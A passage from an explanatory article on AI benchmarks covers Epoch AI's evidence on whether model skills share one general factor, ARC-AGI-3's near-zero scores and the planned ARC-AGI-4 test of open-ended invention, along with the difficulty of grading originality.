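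Epoch AI finds some evidence for the contingent explanation in a second, smaller dimension of its data, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models stood out at tasks such as operating a computer, but were relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on every task, Anthropic's work on coding agents should have made the models better at mathematics too. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, because the second dimension was barely distinguishable from noise. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to buy if skills transferred easily.

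Much of the disagreement depends on how often useful work involves something that no developer has prepared a model for. This happens constantly when a scientist investigates an unexplained result. It may be rare for an accountant's software assistant, and a company choosing one would learn more from a week's trial on its own accounts than from any ARC score. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether its scores follow the general factor, which could help decide between the two explanations. ARC-AGI-3 was a good candidate in March 2026, but nearly every model scored so close to zero that the scores hardly varied.

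### ARC-AGI-4 and the ability to invent

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. It targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The foundation had named that in September as a possible topic for its next benchmarks.

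Tasks that require open-ended innovation may not be easy for humans. ARC Prize says that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", but this is true of humanity over centuries, and most people never make a scientific discovery. If ARC-AGI-4 required such inventions, two in ten members of the public probably couldn't produce one in half an hour. The benchmark would become a test for experts, and ARC Prize would lose its main argument for why failure reveals a basic gap in AI.

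People invent on a small scale all the time. Children make up games with their own rules, and someone without a screwdriver may try a coin. Tasks like these could still be easy for people, but they are harder to mark than a grid. A program can check whether an improvised tool works, but it can't easily check whether the idea was new to the solver. A model that has read about thousands of improvised tools may just remember one. If the foundation asks judges to rate originality instead, it gives up the automatic marking that all its benchmarks have relied on.
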